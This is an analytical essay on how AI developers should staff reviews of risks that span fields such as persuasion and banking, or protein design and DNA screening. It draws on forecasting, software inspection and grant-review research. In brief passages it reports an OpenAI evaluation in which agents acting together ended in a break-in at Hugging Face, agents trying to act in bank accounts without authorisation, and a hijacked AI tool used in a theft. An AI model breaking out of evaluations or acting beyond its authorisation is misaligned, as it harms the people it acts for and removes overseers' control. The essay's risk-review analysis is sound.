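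Finally, pressure to agree can keep a mixed team from using what its members know. On each half of a cross-domain risk, the team has one member who knows a great deal and others who know almost nothing. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes experiments in which pairs of people made joint judgements about what they had seen. Pairs with similar ability did better than their better member did alone, but pairs with unequal ability did worse. Perceptual tasks differ greatly from safety reviews, and a virologist would probably defer to a bank supervisor about banks. But a team that counts every opinion equally, or waits until everyone is convinced, may still lose the specialist knowledge it recruited its members for.

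The two specialists from the opening calculation show how much this could cost. Suppose that they drop any concern that they don't both recognise. Each half of the risk now has a 9% chance of surviving, and both halves survive less than 1% of the time:

(0.9 × 0.1)² = 0.8%

The same people would have caught the risk 17% of the time working apart, and 83% of the time if they had pooled everything they knew. Two generalists who had to agree would catch it 6% of the time, so a developer that requires unanimity would do better without specialists.

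The National Research Council holds that collaboration can be useful without consensus. It cites research in private companies, where people were most satisfied with "consensus with qualification", in which the final document gives the majority's view and preserves the dissent. Their satisfaction doesn't show that the practice makes reports more accurate, but it would suit cross-domain risks, because the person who disagrees may be the only one who knows the field. For example, a report to a developer's board could give the team's estimate that a model creates a 0.4% yearly chance of a rumour-driven bank failure, along with the bank supervisor's reasons for thinking that the figure is much too low.

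## Do the dangerous combinations stay hidden from reviewers of each part?

If at least one single-domain test always caught a serious combination, siloed review would be enough and developers could avoid the trouble of mixed teams. A few recent cases give some idea of whether this happens. The relevant questions in each are which fields were involved, who noticed the problem, and whether a good reviewer from only one of those fields would have noticed it too. Since almost any disaster looks avoidable if the imagined reviewer is brilliant, "good" here means only someone who tests their own field thoroughly and knows the attacks already seen in it.

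### Rumours and bank deposits

The February 2025 study of AI-written rumours by Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper combined persuasion and finance. According to Tech Monitor, the study polled 500 UK residents, and 60.8% said they were likely to move their money. The margin of sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. To find out how much AI adds, the researchers would have to compare these answers with reactions to rumours written by people.

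The two firms projected that 1,000 adverts would lead at least 405 people to withdraw their money. At an average balance of £8,267, that comes to about £3.3 million, or as much as £10.7 million if people also share the story. Based on the poll alone, the figure would be 608 people in every 1,000, so the researchers seem to have allowed for some who wouldn't follow through. If only a tenth of the 608 withdrew their money, the total would be about £0.5 million.

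A bank supervisor would probably object instead to the study's estimate of how much money adverts could move. When the study appeared, UK deposit insurance covered up to £85,000 per customer at each bank, so someone with £8,267 had little reason to join a bank run. The uninsured deposits that left Silicon Valley Bank belonged largely to companies. The study's rate of up to £1 million for every £10 of adverts also implies that £10,000 could move £1 billion. If that were close to true, somebody would probably have tried it by now. The two firms knew about disinformation and publicity, but their work on banking was weaker.

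Financial regulators had made the connection before the UK study. In January 2024, investingLive's *The ECB has asked some banks to monitor social media* (2024) relayed a Reuters report that the European Central Bank (ECB) wanted some banks to watch online for early signs of a bank run. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the financial system for the G20 countries, warned that malicious actors could use generative AI to set off bank runs, according to Cyprus Mail. However, regulators had recently watched Silicon Valley Bank fail, and it is much less clear that they would have made the connection in 2022.

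The banks seem to have been slower. The study found that most focused on defending against cyberattacks and paid less attention to disinformation. It recommended that they hire disinformation specialists and connect their threat monitoring with their transaction monitoring, which is in effect a call for mixed teams.

### What central banks have said since

Central banks have more recently warned mostly about cyberattacks and AI agents, which are systems that can act on behalf of a customer or company. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee thought financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system. It expected the risks to grow, perhaps quickly, and asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

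By November it was warning more specifically that autonomous systems could make deposits move faster and leave banks and regulators less time to respond, even if each system did what its designers intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The same month, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, also warned that agents might detect signs of strain at a bank and move deposits automatically, as EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports. Large banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable authorisation.

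Even a very thorough test of one of these agents might find nothing wrong, because the agent is moving a customer's money out of a weak bank, as the customer wants. The danger appears only when many agents do this at once. But economists have long understood bank runs this way, and Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model in 1983. A banking specialist doesn't need a generalist to point out the problem, though an AI tester who has never studied banks could easily overlook it.

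Financial regulators also employ people to study how risks combine. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks at the financial system as a whole, while other supervisors oversee individual banks. Sky News' *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in July the Bank thought several weaknesses had become more likely to cause trouble at the same time, which could amplify their combined effect.

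Even so, many of the public warnings deal with one danger at a time. EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026) reports that the ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, called AI-amplified cyber threats the biggest immediate concern for global finance. TechCentral.ie's *ECB requires banks to submit AI cyber strategy by 31 October* (2026) reports that the ECB had already told banks to submit plans against such threats by the end of October. The Central Bank of Malta's *Warning* (2026) is about deepfake videos of central bank governors. These dangers could combine if an agent monitored the news for signs of strain, because a fake video of a governor might then set off withdrawals even if no depositor believed it. Barr came close to this idea when he said that manipulated inputs could disrupt markets in which traders rely on similar models.

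For now the scenario is speculative. In a survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of those that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, but only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. Someone may still have a motive to bring the scenario about. Popowicz (2026), in *Ex-intelligence chief warns central banks to be vigilant*, reports that David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told a Bank of England conference that efforts to destabilise the financial system are increasingly likely.

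Researchers can study rumours and withdrawals together without endangering a real bank. In *Bank Run, Interrupted*, a single researcher used a language model to simulate a representative population of depositors, showed them a viral panic post and varied how the bank replied. A second model then simulated how withdrawals spread from one depositor to the next. Multiplying customers by average balances would leave out this spread. Direct, personal messages with strong reassurances substantially reduced the simulated depositors' intention to withdraw. The researcher checked the simulation against human answers, but those may also differ from what people do in a panic.

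### Designed proteins and DNA orders

A case that combined biology and software alarmed the public much less. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers' orders. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, call this the natural place for a safeguard, because it is where a digital design becomes a physical molecule. In October 2025 *Science* published a study led by Microsoft, *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools*. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues found that the screening tools did not reliably recognise some harmful proteins after AI software had redesigned them. The team worked only on computers and made none of the proteins, so the study showed a gap in the screening but not that the redesigned proteins would cause harm.

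Someone who reviewed the design software alone would have found that it designed proteins well, as intended, and someone who checked the screening tools against known threats would have found that they worked. Both reviewers would have reported accurately, but neither would have mentioned the gap.

The people who thought of the risk and started the work came close to being specialists in both biology and AI. Bruce Wittmann had trained in protein engineering before joining Microsoft, and Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, has a medical degree and a long record in AI research. A mixed team that included DNA companies and the makers of screening tools then did most of the work of measuring the weakness and repairing it.

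A good reviewer who specialized in screening could have found the same weakness by trying the latest design software against the tools. That reviewer would only have needed to keep up with new software that many biologists already used, not to know about finance or propaganda. Still, the test that found the weakness began at a software company, not at one of the firms that make or rely on the screening tools.

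The team also borrowed from computer security when it disclosed the problem. Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the people who can repair it, give them time to do so and then publish. Wittmann, Horvitz and their colleagues told the tools' makers in confidence, helped to develop and distribute fixes, and then published the general result. A nonprofit organisation controls access to the sensitive details. The fixes greatly improved detection but did not make it perfect.

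They also help only where companies screen their orders. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, notes that the US government had still not finished an updated screening framework due in August 2025. Computer security offered a good procedure for disclosure, but it couldn't supply rules requiring every company to use the result.

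Since then the combination has become part of ordinary biology testing. Chan and colleagues describe a newer set of tests for AI agents that covers both DNA-order screening and laboratory automation. A biology team that uses these tests can detect the danger without asking anyone from another field, much as security teams now test for phishing. Reviewers are therefore most likely to miss a combination before someone has noticed it and written a test for it.

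The next such combination may involve tools that large AI developers don't make. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled tools for biology across 76 countries. Researchers examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5% of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. A frontier safety framework covers a developer's own models, so nobody is responsible under it for testing what these tools could do together.

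### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's own investigation, which Futurism covered, described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The theft involved deception, software and finance.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the only new part of the attack was the hijacked AI tool, which belonged to Binance, and that the other steps needed no AI. On this view, the change was that the victim had AI, whether or not the attacker did.

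An earlier theft supports Segal's view. In 2022, hackers whom the US government linked to North Korea stole more than $500 million in cryptocurrency from a network used by the online game Axie Infinity. The Block reported that they got in through a fake job offer to an engineer. Anyone responsible for security at a cryptocurrency exchange in 2026 had good reason to know about that trick. A competent reviewer could have thought of it without a psychologist's help, and would mainly have had to ask what a thief could do after taking over the AI tool.

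But a single new step can matter more than all the familiar ones if it gets the attacker past the bottleneck. To judge how much the tool mattered, investigators would have to find out whether the thieves could have taken the money without it. If the thieves could have, investigators would learn little about AI from the case. If not, a specialist in the security of AI tools might have stopped the theft without understanding the rest of the plan.

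A developer's tests would have been unlikely to help in either case, because the AI tool was one the victim used. Even a model that never helps criminals can give an attacker access to a system if the attacker takes control of it. The developer may not know what access each customer gives the model, and the customer may know little about how such tools fail. The relevant knowledge is split between two organisations as much as between two fields, so adding a generalist to the developer's review team would not bring it together.

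The remaining case began in a single domain, cybersecurity. In July 2026, an OpenAI evaluation became a problem of agents acting together and ended with a break-in at Hugging Face. CSIS describes the break-in as a case where capability and loss of control multiplied the risk.

### Judging with hindsight

A good specialist could probably have caught much of the danger in the bank, DNA and Binance cases, though an AI developer would not have thought to ask a banking specialist. This gives some support to the case for specialists, but it relies on judgements that anyone can make now that the connections are known.

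In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that such judgements can be misleading. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, he gave people descriptions of unfamiliar events, some of them historical, and asked how likely various outcomes had been. People who had been told which outcome occurred rated it as more likely than people who hadn't, and they could not set that knowledge aside when he asked them to. Someone who reads that a sham interview preceded a theft will easily see the connection, but before the theft the interview was one of a great many things a security team could have worried about.

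The same doubt applies to a broader claim in the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, where Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods. That may well be right, but even when a method exists, no one may have a reason to apply it to the right pair of abilities at the right time.

Another problem is that the known cases include only combinations that somebody noticed. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 100 dangerous combinations. A good single-domain review would reveal 70 of them, and the other 30 are hidden. If half of the 70 and a tenth of the 30 become publicly known, the known cases will include 35 visible combinations and only three hidden ones. Hidden combinations will seem to make up about 8% of the total, when their true share is 30%.

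Published cases could also overstate the share of hidden combinations. A specialist who catches a danger early may add a filter and tell nobody outside the company, while a surprising link between two fields makes a good paper or news story. If only 2% of the visible combinations became public, the public would hear of one or two of them and the same three hidden ones, so about two thirds of the known cases would be hidden combinations. Nobody knows which error is larger, so we can't tell from the published cases how common hidden combinations are.

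Three cases would be too few even without these problems. If they were a random sample and a good specialist could have caught all three, hidden combinations could still make up as much as 63% of all dangerous combinations. At that rate, a random sample of three would include no hidden ones about 5% of the time (0.37³).

### A record of near misses

Better evidence would come from near misses, in which somebody found a dangerous combination before it did any harm. In aviation, NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976 that lets American pilots and other aviation workers report mistakes and close calls with some protection from penalties. AI has no system as established. The OECD keeps a monitor that separates incidents, in which AI has caused harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. But the monitor relies on news articles, so it would miss a danger that a developer's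 own staff found and fixed quietly.

Bengio and colleagues call for shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents, and for fast, broad screening for unknown risks before developers release a model. CSIS wants government agencies that buy frontier systems to require incident reporting. Both proposals would help, but reports of incidents alone can't settle whether siloed review is enough. For that, developers would have to record each combination that anyone proposed during a review, including those that turned out to be harmless:

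- what each field's report concluded before anyone discussed the combination
- who proposed the combination, and what that person's background was
- which attacker it would help, and what it would let that attacker do
- what later tests showed
- whether any field's report would have led to an adequate safeguard anyway

The entry about the attacker matters because the same skill helps some attackers more than others, as with the disgruntled employee who already knows the target. CSIS gives the example of AI that can produce propaganda but can't supply an audience that trusts it. Someone who controls a popular news site already has that audience.

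Hindsight would affect the last entry most. To limit this, the people making that judgement should see only the original reports from each field, with those from dangerous and harmless combinations mixed together, and without being told which are which. They would mark each report that justified a safeguard on its own. The share of dangerous combinations with no marked report would directly measure what siloed review misses. Few developers would need to reorganise their reviews if that share were 2%, but siloed review would be very hard to defend if it were 30%.

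If the true share were around 20%, the record would need about 60 confirmed dangerous combinations for researchers to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. A single developer might take years to find that many, so several would have to combine their records. The DNA case suggests they could do this safely by first telling the people who can fix a problem and later publishing only a general account.

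A record of near misses still leaves out the combinations that nobody noticed. Researchers could estimate their number with a method that ecologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. In an AI review, two teams would search the same model separately. Suppose one found 20 dangerous combinations, the other found 15, and 10 were on both lists. The estimated total would be

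20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together, the teams would have found 25 different combinations, so about five would remain undiscovered. This estimate would be too low if both teams tended to miss the same things, so it would be better to put specialists on one team and generalists on the other.

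## Who finds, and who undervalues, what lies between fields?

A count of what two teams missed doesn't settle which kind of reviewer finds more. Software researchers have tested this with flaws they had planted or could at least list. Their experiments test whether reviewers notice a problem, while research on grant applications studies a later step, when a reviewer scores an idea that crosses fields and that somebody else has already proposed. Someone who is good at noticing combinations might still give a low score to one that a colleague suggests.

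### Double specialists and a telephone bank

The most useful evidence on double specialists comes from Nielsen's (1992) *Finding usability problems through heuristic evaluation*, in which 64 people looked for flaws in the printed record of one call to a bank's telephone service. The customer, who wanted to move $1,000 between two accounts, keyed in the account details and the amount in cents, confirmed the transfer, and only then heard, "You do not have access to use this function." Nielsen's final list had 16 flaws. Eight were major, meaning they could seriously confuse customers or lead them into errors.

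The reviewers were 31 computing students with no training in interface design, 19 specialists in usability (the study of how easily people can use a system), and 14 experts in both usability and telephone services of this kind.

| | Students | Usability specialists | Double specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One reviewer, all flaws** | 22% | 41% | 60% |
| **One reviewer, major flaws** | 29% | 46% | 61% |
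| **Groups** | Five find 51% | Three find 74%, five find 87% | Two find 81%, three find 90% |

Even a double specialist missed two flaws in five. That is in line with four earlier experiments in *Heuristic evaluation of user interfaces* (Nielsen and Molich, 1990), in which individuals found between 20% and 51% of the problems. The groups did much better, but their members never met. Nielsen drew them at random and counted a flaw as found if any of them had reported it. The group figures therefore assume that members pool their findings perfectly, which real teams seldom do.

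Most of the double specialists' lead came from five flaws that had to do with the telephone. For example, the service told callers to "enter one for account information", so they had to remember the number before they knew whether they wanted that option. On a screen the order would hardly matter. Only 11% of the usability specialists noticed this flaw, compared with 71% of the double specialists. Across the five telephone flaws, Nielsen's figures average 32% for the usability specialists and 73% for the double specialists. On the other 11 flaws, the averages are 45% and 54%.

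Adding more specialists of the same kind would not easily close this gap. If reviewers notice flaws independently, two usability specialists would together find about 61% of the whole list, about the same as one double specialist. But they would have only a 21% chance of noticing the problem with the menu, and it would take ten or eleven of them to match one double specialist on that problem. Similarly, a developer that adds more virologists to its biology team may find more biological dangers, but few more of the dangers that biology shares with finance.

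This is encouraging for double specialists, but the study had no telephone engineers without usability training, so it didn't test whether one double specialist does better than a pair of experts, one from each field. It also didn't test generalists, since the students were beginners. Screen usability and telephone usability are also closely related, whereas few people know both virology and banking.

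Nielsen also compiled the list from the reviewers' own reports. His original list lacked six of the 16 flaws, including three of the five telephone ones, although he had chosen the exercise and knew the method well. A flaw that all 64 people overlooked would not be on the list, so the percentages may be too high.

Nielsen also sorted 211 flaws from this and five other interfaces by where they lay. Reviewers could find 43 of them only by comparing two elements, which typically looked fine separately but caused trouble together. The telephone service, for instance, told callers to "press" a key in one place and to "enter" it in another. A single reviewer found 31% of these flaws and 38% of those within one element, and differences of this kind were not statistically significant. Combinations may therefore be only slightly harder to find when one person looks at both parts. In siloed review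 nobody looks at both, because the persuasion expert never sees the results on balance sheets.

Reviewers also had trouble noticing what was missing, such as advice on how to solve a problem. When a system existed only on paper, one reviewer found 33% of these omissions and about half of the other flaws. In working systems, omissions were no harder to find than other flaws, probably because people got stuck without the missing parts. If the same holds for AI reviews, a generalist who only reads other teams' reports will miss things that would be obvious to someone trying to carry out a whole plan with the model.

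### Giving reviewers different jobs

Since double specialists are scarce, a developer might prefer to give its existing reviewers different things to look for. In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues tried this with professional developers at a NASA software laboratory. They planted errors in requirements documents, which describe what a program has to do. One 17-page document, on a cash machine, had 29 planted errors.

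On the first day the developers reviewed documents in their usual way. Two days later each learned to read from the perspective of a tester, a designer or a user. The tester made up tests for every requirement, the designer drafted a design, and the user wrote a manual. They answered questions as they worked. A tester, for instance, asked whether a similar test of another requirement would give a contradictory result.

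Basili and colleagues then combined the reports of three readers, one from each perspective, and counted the planted errors that at least one of them found. In the main run in 1995, these simulated teams found 62% of the errors in general documents, compared with 48% for teams that read in the usual way. For NASA documents, the figures were 85% and 79%. The gains in a pilot run the year before were smaller, at 53% against 44% for general documents and 31% against 30% for NASA documents, and could have been due to chance.

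The researchers planted the errors, so they could count even those that everybody missed, an advantage over Nielsen's study. But everyone used the usual method first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. On general documents in 1995, the average reader went from finding 25% of the errors to 32%, and the teams improved by about the same proportion. Much of the benefit could therefore have come from closer reading, and less from covering different ground.

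Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the perspectives really different?*, tested whether the perspectives led people to find different errors. They gave two of the same documents to 30 students, ten for each perspective, and found no significant difference between the groups in how many errors they found, how quickly they found them or which ones they found. According to their simulations, 30 students were enough to reveal fairly small differences.

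They also summarised nine earlier studies of this method and a related one. Five found a significant benefit, and four found none or had mixed results. One suggested explanation is that some studies used a document about cruise control, which was more common in American cars than in European cars. If so, the American readers may have benefited from knowing the subject as well as from having a method.

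Assigning readers a perspective gives them a purpose but no knowledge. In NASA's 1995 run, Basili and colleagues assigned the perspectives at random, and people with more years in the relevant role found no more errors. Less experienced developers seemed to follow the instructions more closely, while some experienced ones went back to their usual methods ("I reverted to what I normally do"). Telling a virologist to think like a bank supervisor might make them more attentive, but they wouldn't learn from it that large deposits often exceed the insurance limit. Nielsen's double specialists found the telephone flaws because they had worked with such services.

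In several of the studies that Regnell and colleagues summarised, the reviewers met after reading alone. The meetings brought no net improvement, because the teams dropped about as many errors that members had already found as they found new ones. This is further evidence that pooling is hard, but the result probably understates the value of meetings for cross-domain risks, because one careful reader could find any of the planted errors alone. In the bank case, the persuasion expert and the supervisor may each know only half of the danger, so it might not appear in a list of what each noticed separately.

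The tasks in all these experiments were also easier than reviewing an AI model. The reviewers knew that the flaws were there and could read all of the documents, which were at most 31 pages long. Nobody can check everything a language model might do, and the bank risk lies partly in the banking system, outside the model. Reviewers who find 41% or 60% of the flaws in a telephone menu will probably find a smaller share of dangerous combinations.

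### Estimating what everyone missed

In a real review nobody knows the total, which is why the ecologists' method is attractive. In the earlier example, two teams listed 20 and 15 dangerous combinations, with 10 on both lists. Multiplying the lengths of the lists and dividing by the overlap gave a total of 30, five more than the teams had found. This works because the first team found 10 of the second team's 15, which suggests that it finds about two thirds of whatever is there, and its 20 are two thirds of 30. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, calculate the missing ones directly from what only one team found:

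10 × 5 ÷ 10 = 5

Both versions assume that whether the first team found a combination doesn't affect how likely the second team is to list it.

Even if that is true, the estimate is rough. The statistician Douglas Chapman's version, which corrects for small numbers, gives a total of 29.5 with a standard error of about 3.4, so the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 25 (nothing left to find) to 36 (11 still missing). *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* warns that with fewer than four reviewers no version is accurate enough, and that the estimates may be substantially too low.

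El-Emam and Laitenberger are more optimistic because they judge the estimate only by whether it leads to the right decision. They simulated inspections of a document with 30 flaws under 48 sets of conditions, 1,000 times each. Chapman's version led to better decisions about whether to reinspect the document than the usual practice of never reinspecting. In one of their examples, inspectors have found 20 of the 30 flaws, but the method estimates a total of 24, so the inspectors believe they have found 83% when they have found 67%. If their target is 57%, the average for software inspections, they are right to stop. But if their target is 80%, which would still be modest for catastrophic risks, they would stop too early.

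Siloed review makes the estimate almost meaningless. Suppose a biology team lists 20 dangers and a cyber team lists 15, and only one is on both lists because each team searched its own field. The formula gives

20 × 15 ÷ 1 = 300

If the lists had nothing in common, the formula would divide by zero and give no answer. The overlap is small because the developer told the teams to look in different places, so we can infer almost nothing from it about how many dangers are left.

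The same problem affects a developer that puts specialists on one team and generalists on the other. This makes the teams less likely to miss the same things, but it can also make the estimate far too high. Suppose there are 40 dangerous combinations. For 20 of them, noticing the danger depends mainly on technical detail, and for the other 20 it depends mainly on broad knowledge. A specialist team finds 80% of the technical ones and 20% of the broad ones, while a generalist team does the reverse. On average, the results would be:

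| | Combinations found | Estimated total | Share apparently found | Share really found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two specialist teams** | 26 | 29 | 90% | 66% |
| **One specialist team, one generalist team** | 34 | 63 | 54% | 84% |

The contrasting teams find more, but the estimate makes their search look much worse. A developer that trusted the estimate would choose the two specialist teams and release the model with 14 combinations undiscovered.

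One remedy is to put both kinds of reviewer on each team. A team that combined the finds of a specialist group and a generalist group would have an 84% chance of finding each of the 40 combinations, whether technical or broad. Two such teams would correctly estimate the total at 40. But they would need twice as many people, who would have to report everything they noticed.

Dividing the reviewers differently doesn't help with a risk that none of them could see. Suppose another 20 combinations depend on banking, and nobody on either team knows banking. Those 20 would change neither team's list nor any of the estimates.

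Reviewers can miss whole classes of problem in this way. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark from a security company, compared AI reviewers' findings with a list of flaws found by the company's own code scanner. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, found every listed flaw that would let an attacker slip commands into a database, but none that would let a malicious website send requests in a user's name. Two reviewers with this same blind spot would agree closely on the database flaws and report nothing about the malicious requests, so the method would suggest that they had missed hardly anything.

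In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (November 2026), Theodoro tested the method on AI agents, whose logs can miss some of their actions. He compared incomplete logs to estimate how many actions were missing from all of them. When the logs lost records independently, the 95% range contained the true number about 95% of the time. He then made losses a fifth more common among the actions that one of the logs could never show. The range now contained the true number only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before, so a user would have had no warning.

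In a live test, Theodoro got much better estimates by comparing two activity logs with a different kind of record, which showed what the agents had changed by the end. The range contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, but in only 10 when he used the activity logs alone. He had excluded 23 other runs because of data problems. Counting these as failures lowers the success rate to 90% and leaves it unclear whether the method met his target. For an AI review, user reports after release might help in a similar way, since users don't choose what to try from the developer's list of risks.

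The overlap can give a developer a reason to search again, but it can't show that nothing is left. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues reviewed the research on software inspections and found that most studies evaluated the method, so they called for more experience of using it. A developer could also copy Basili and colleagues and plant known combinations in the reports from each field. If reviewers found six out of ten, they would probably have found about 60% of the real combinations that were equally hard to notice. But somebody has to invent the planted combinations, so they will tend to resemble dangers people already know about.

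### Scoring ideas that cross fields

After someone proposes a combination of fields, others have to decide whether it deserves attention. The closest well-studied case is the grant application, where the applicants have already chosen the combination and may have spent weeks explaining why the fields belong together. An AI risk has no such explanation until someone has imagined it. Studies of grants therefore can't show who would think of the rumour-driven bank run, but they may give some idea of how reviewers would judge it after a generalist had written it up.

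Ideas that lie between fields seem to do badly. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed all 18,476 proposals submitted over five years to a major Australian Research Council programme. They measured how interdisciplinary each proposal was from the research fields its applicants had listed, giving distant fields more weight than neighbouring ones. The more interdisciplinary a proposal was, the less likely it was to be funded, even after they allowed for the number of collaborators, the main field and the type of institution.

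The data can't show that reviewers undervalued these proposals, because the low success rate could reflect lower quality. A proposal that spans several fields is harder to write and may be less coherent, and some applicants may add a second field only because it sounds good.

Interdisciplinary work may also score lower because reviewers use rating scales differently. In *Reliability and Comparability of Peer Review Results*, Rons and Spruyt (2006) studied ratings of research teams at two Belgian universities and found that how experts turn opinions into numbers could substantially influence the outcome. In three of 12 disciplines at one university, the experts' ratings of the same teams weren't significantly correlated. If biologists give good work an 8 and economists give it a 6, a good proposal that joins the two fields and has one reviewer from each would average 7. It would lose to good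 proposals in biology alone, although neither reviewer thought less of it. Rons and Spruyt didn't test interdisciplinary work separately, so this is only a possible explanation.

Whatever the cause, a small difference in scores can matter a lot when few ideas get through. If 15% of proposals receive funding and scores follow a bell curve, a penalty of a fifth of a standard deviation lowers a proposal's chance of funding from 15% to about 11%. A developer that has time to test only the highest-rated scenarios would likewise test fewer cross-domain ones, even if its reviewers marked them down only slightly.

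In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at a medical school and assigned proposals to reviewers at random, with applicants' names hidden. This design can rule out some of the alternative explanations. Across 2,130 scores, reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, and also to highly novel ones. The researchers measured novelty by pairs of subject keywords that had not appeared together in earlier publications, which is close to measuring new combinations.

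Random assignment means the experts didn't simply receive worse proposals. But they may have been stricter because they could see real weaknesses, and very novel projects may fail more often, so scores alone can't show whether the reviewers were right.

In an AI review, a low score would mean that a dangerous plan probably wouldn't work. If specialists are harder on plans in their own field because they know the obstacles, their scores help by preventing false alarms. The penalty for novelty is more worrying because a cross-domain risk often consists of an unfamiliar pairing. Asking specialists only about familiar steps might avoid that penalty. A bank supervisor could estimate what would happen to a particular bank if 60% of its uninsured deposits left in a day, without first having to believe that AI rumours could cause the withdrawals. A persuasion expert could estimate how many depositors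 a rumour would move. Somebody else would then have to combine the estimates.

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) studied what reviewers know as well as how they score, using more than 90,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's earlier work, and used related publications to judge the quality of both funded and unfunded applications. To separate bias from knowledge, Li compared permanent members of the review committees with temporary ones, who had similar qualifications but less influence.

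Applicants with close permanent reviewers had a slightly better chance of funding than others with equally good applications. But the close reviewers were also better at telling good applications from bad ones, and this slightly outweighed their bias, so excluding them could have made the decisions worse. This result depends on citations as a measure of quality, so some of the apparent favouritism may be reviewers recognising merit that few others cite.

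Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers were harsher on work close to their own, whereas Li found that they favoured it. The results probably differ because the medical school in Boudreau's study hid applicants' names, while the committees in Li's study knew whose work they were discussing. Reviewers may be strict about ideas in their field but loyal to colleagues who work in it. A dangerous scenario has no applicant, but reviewers could still be loyal to their field. A biologist who fears new limits on research might be slow to accept that an AI model makes some part of biology more dangerous. Li's result suggests keeping such a person on the review and asking others to check the score.

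### What astronomers learned from reviewing one another

Observatories receive so many requests for telescope time that some now ask applicants to review one another's proposals, which spreads the work over many people with different expertise. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of this arrangement with 172 volunteers at the European Southern Observatory. Eight people reviewed each proposal, and the applicants then rated how helpful the comments were. They very rarely rated experts' comments as unhelpful, and rarely rated those from non-experts as very helpful.

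The ALMA observatory in Chile went further and used the method to award most of its observing time. Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process*, report that more than 1,000 people reviewed 1,497 proposals. About 90% of the assignments matched the reviewer's expertise, and applicants rated 73% of the comments as helpful. They rated students' comments about as highly as senior researchers' comments, whereas graduate students in the European trial seemed unable to write very helpful ones. Mentoring may explain the difference, since ALMA required reviewers without a doctorate to have a mentor with one. That would fit Johnston's advice to pair novices with experts, although neither observatory tested it.

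These results support giving specialists a say in the judging, but they are limited evidence about reviewing AI risks that cross domains. A comment can be helpful without being right, and in the European trial, applicants with low-ranked proposals rarely called a comment very helpful. Even the non-experts were astronomers, so they were much closer to the subject of the proposals than a virologist is to banking.

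In the European trial, software inferred reviewers' expertise from their publications, and the results flatly contradicted the reviewers' own descriptions in only about 10% of cases. A developer with a puzzling test result could search for reviewers in the same way, which might help when nobody on the staff knows which field to ask.

The rankings also depended heavily on who reviewed the proposals, which should worry a developer more. Kerzendorf and colleagues repeatedly drew two separate groups of three reviewers for each proposal. When one group placed a proposal in the top quarter, the other did so only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The observatory's regular committee was no more consistent before its members met. If reviewers of AI risks are equally inconsistent, a scenario that one panel dismisses might well have been near the top of another panel's list. Having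 a second panel review a scenario that could kill many people would be an easy precaution.

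## Whose risk estimates prove accurate?

A second panel is useful only if one of the two estimates the risk about right, and people who notice a risk can still badly misjudge its size. A developer that puts the yearly chance of a rumour-driven bank failure at 0.4%, when it is 2%, may see no reason to act. Forecasting records help because we can eventually check whose estimates were closer to what happened. Most of these records concern politics, but a few recent ones concern AI.

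### Tetlock's political experts

Philip Tetlock began testing political experts in the mid-1980s and published the results in 2005. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 people on questions such as how fast an economy would grow or whether an election would strengthen a government. As Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment*, the experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years of experience, and they divided the probability among three outcomes. Their predictions were barely better than assigning each outcome a one-third chance. The experts beat a group of undergraduates, but they were no more accurate in their own specialty than outside it.

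Some knowledge clearly helped people make predictions, but more knowledge soon stopped helping. *The Limits of Expertise*, from The Scholar's Stage, quotes a passage in which Tetlock saw no reason to think that leading political scientists judged emerging situations better than attentive readers of *The New York Times*. This fits the older experiments that Johnston cited, in which experts' predictions were no better than those from simple tables.

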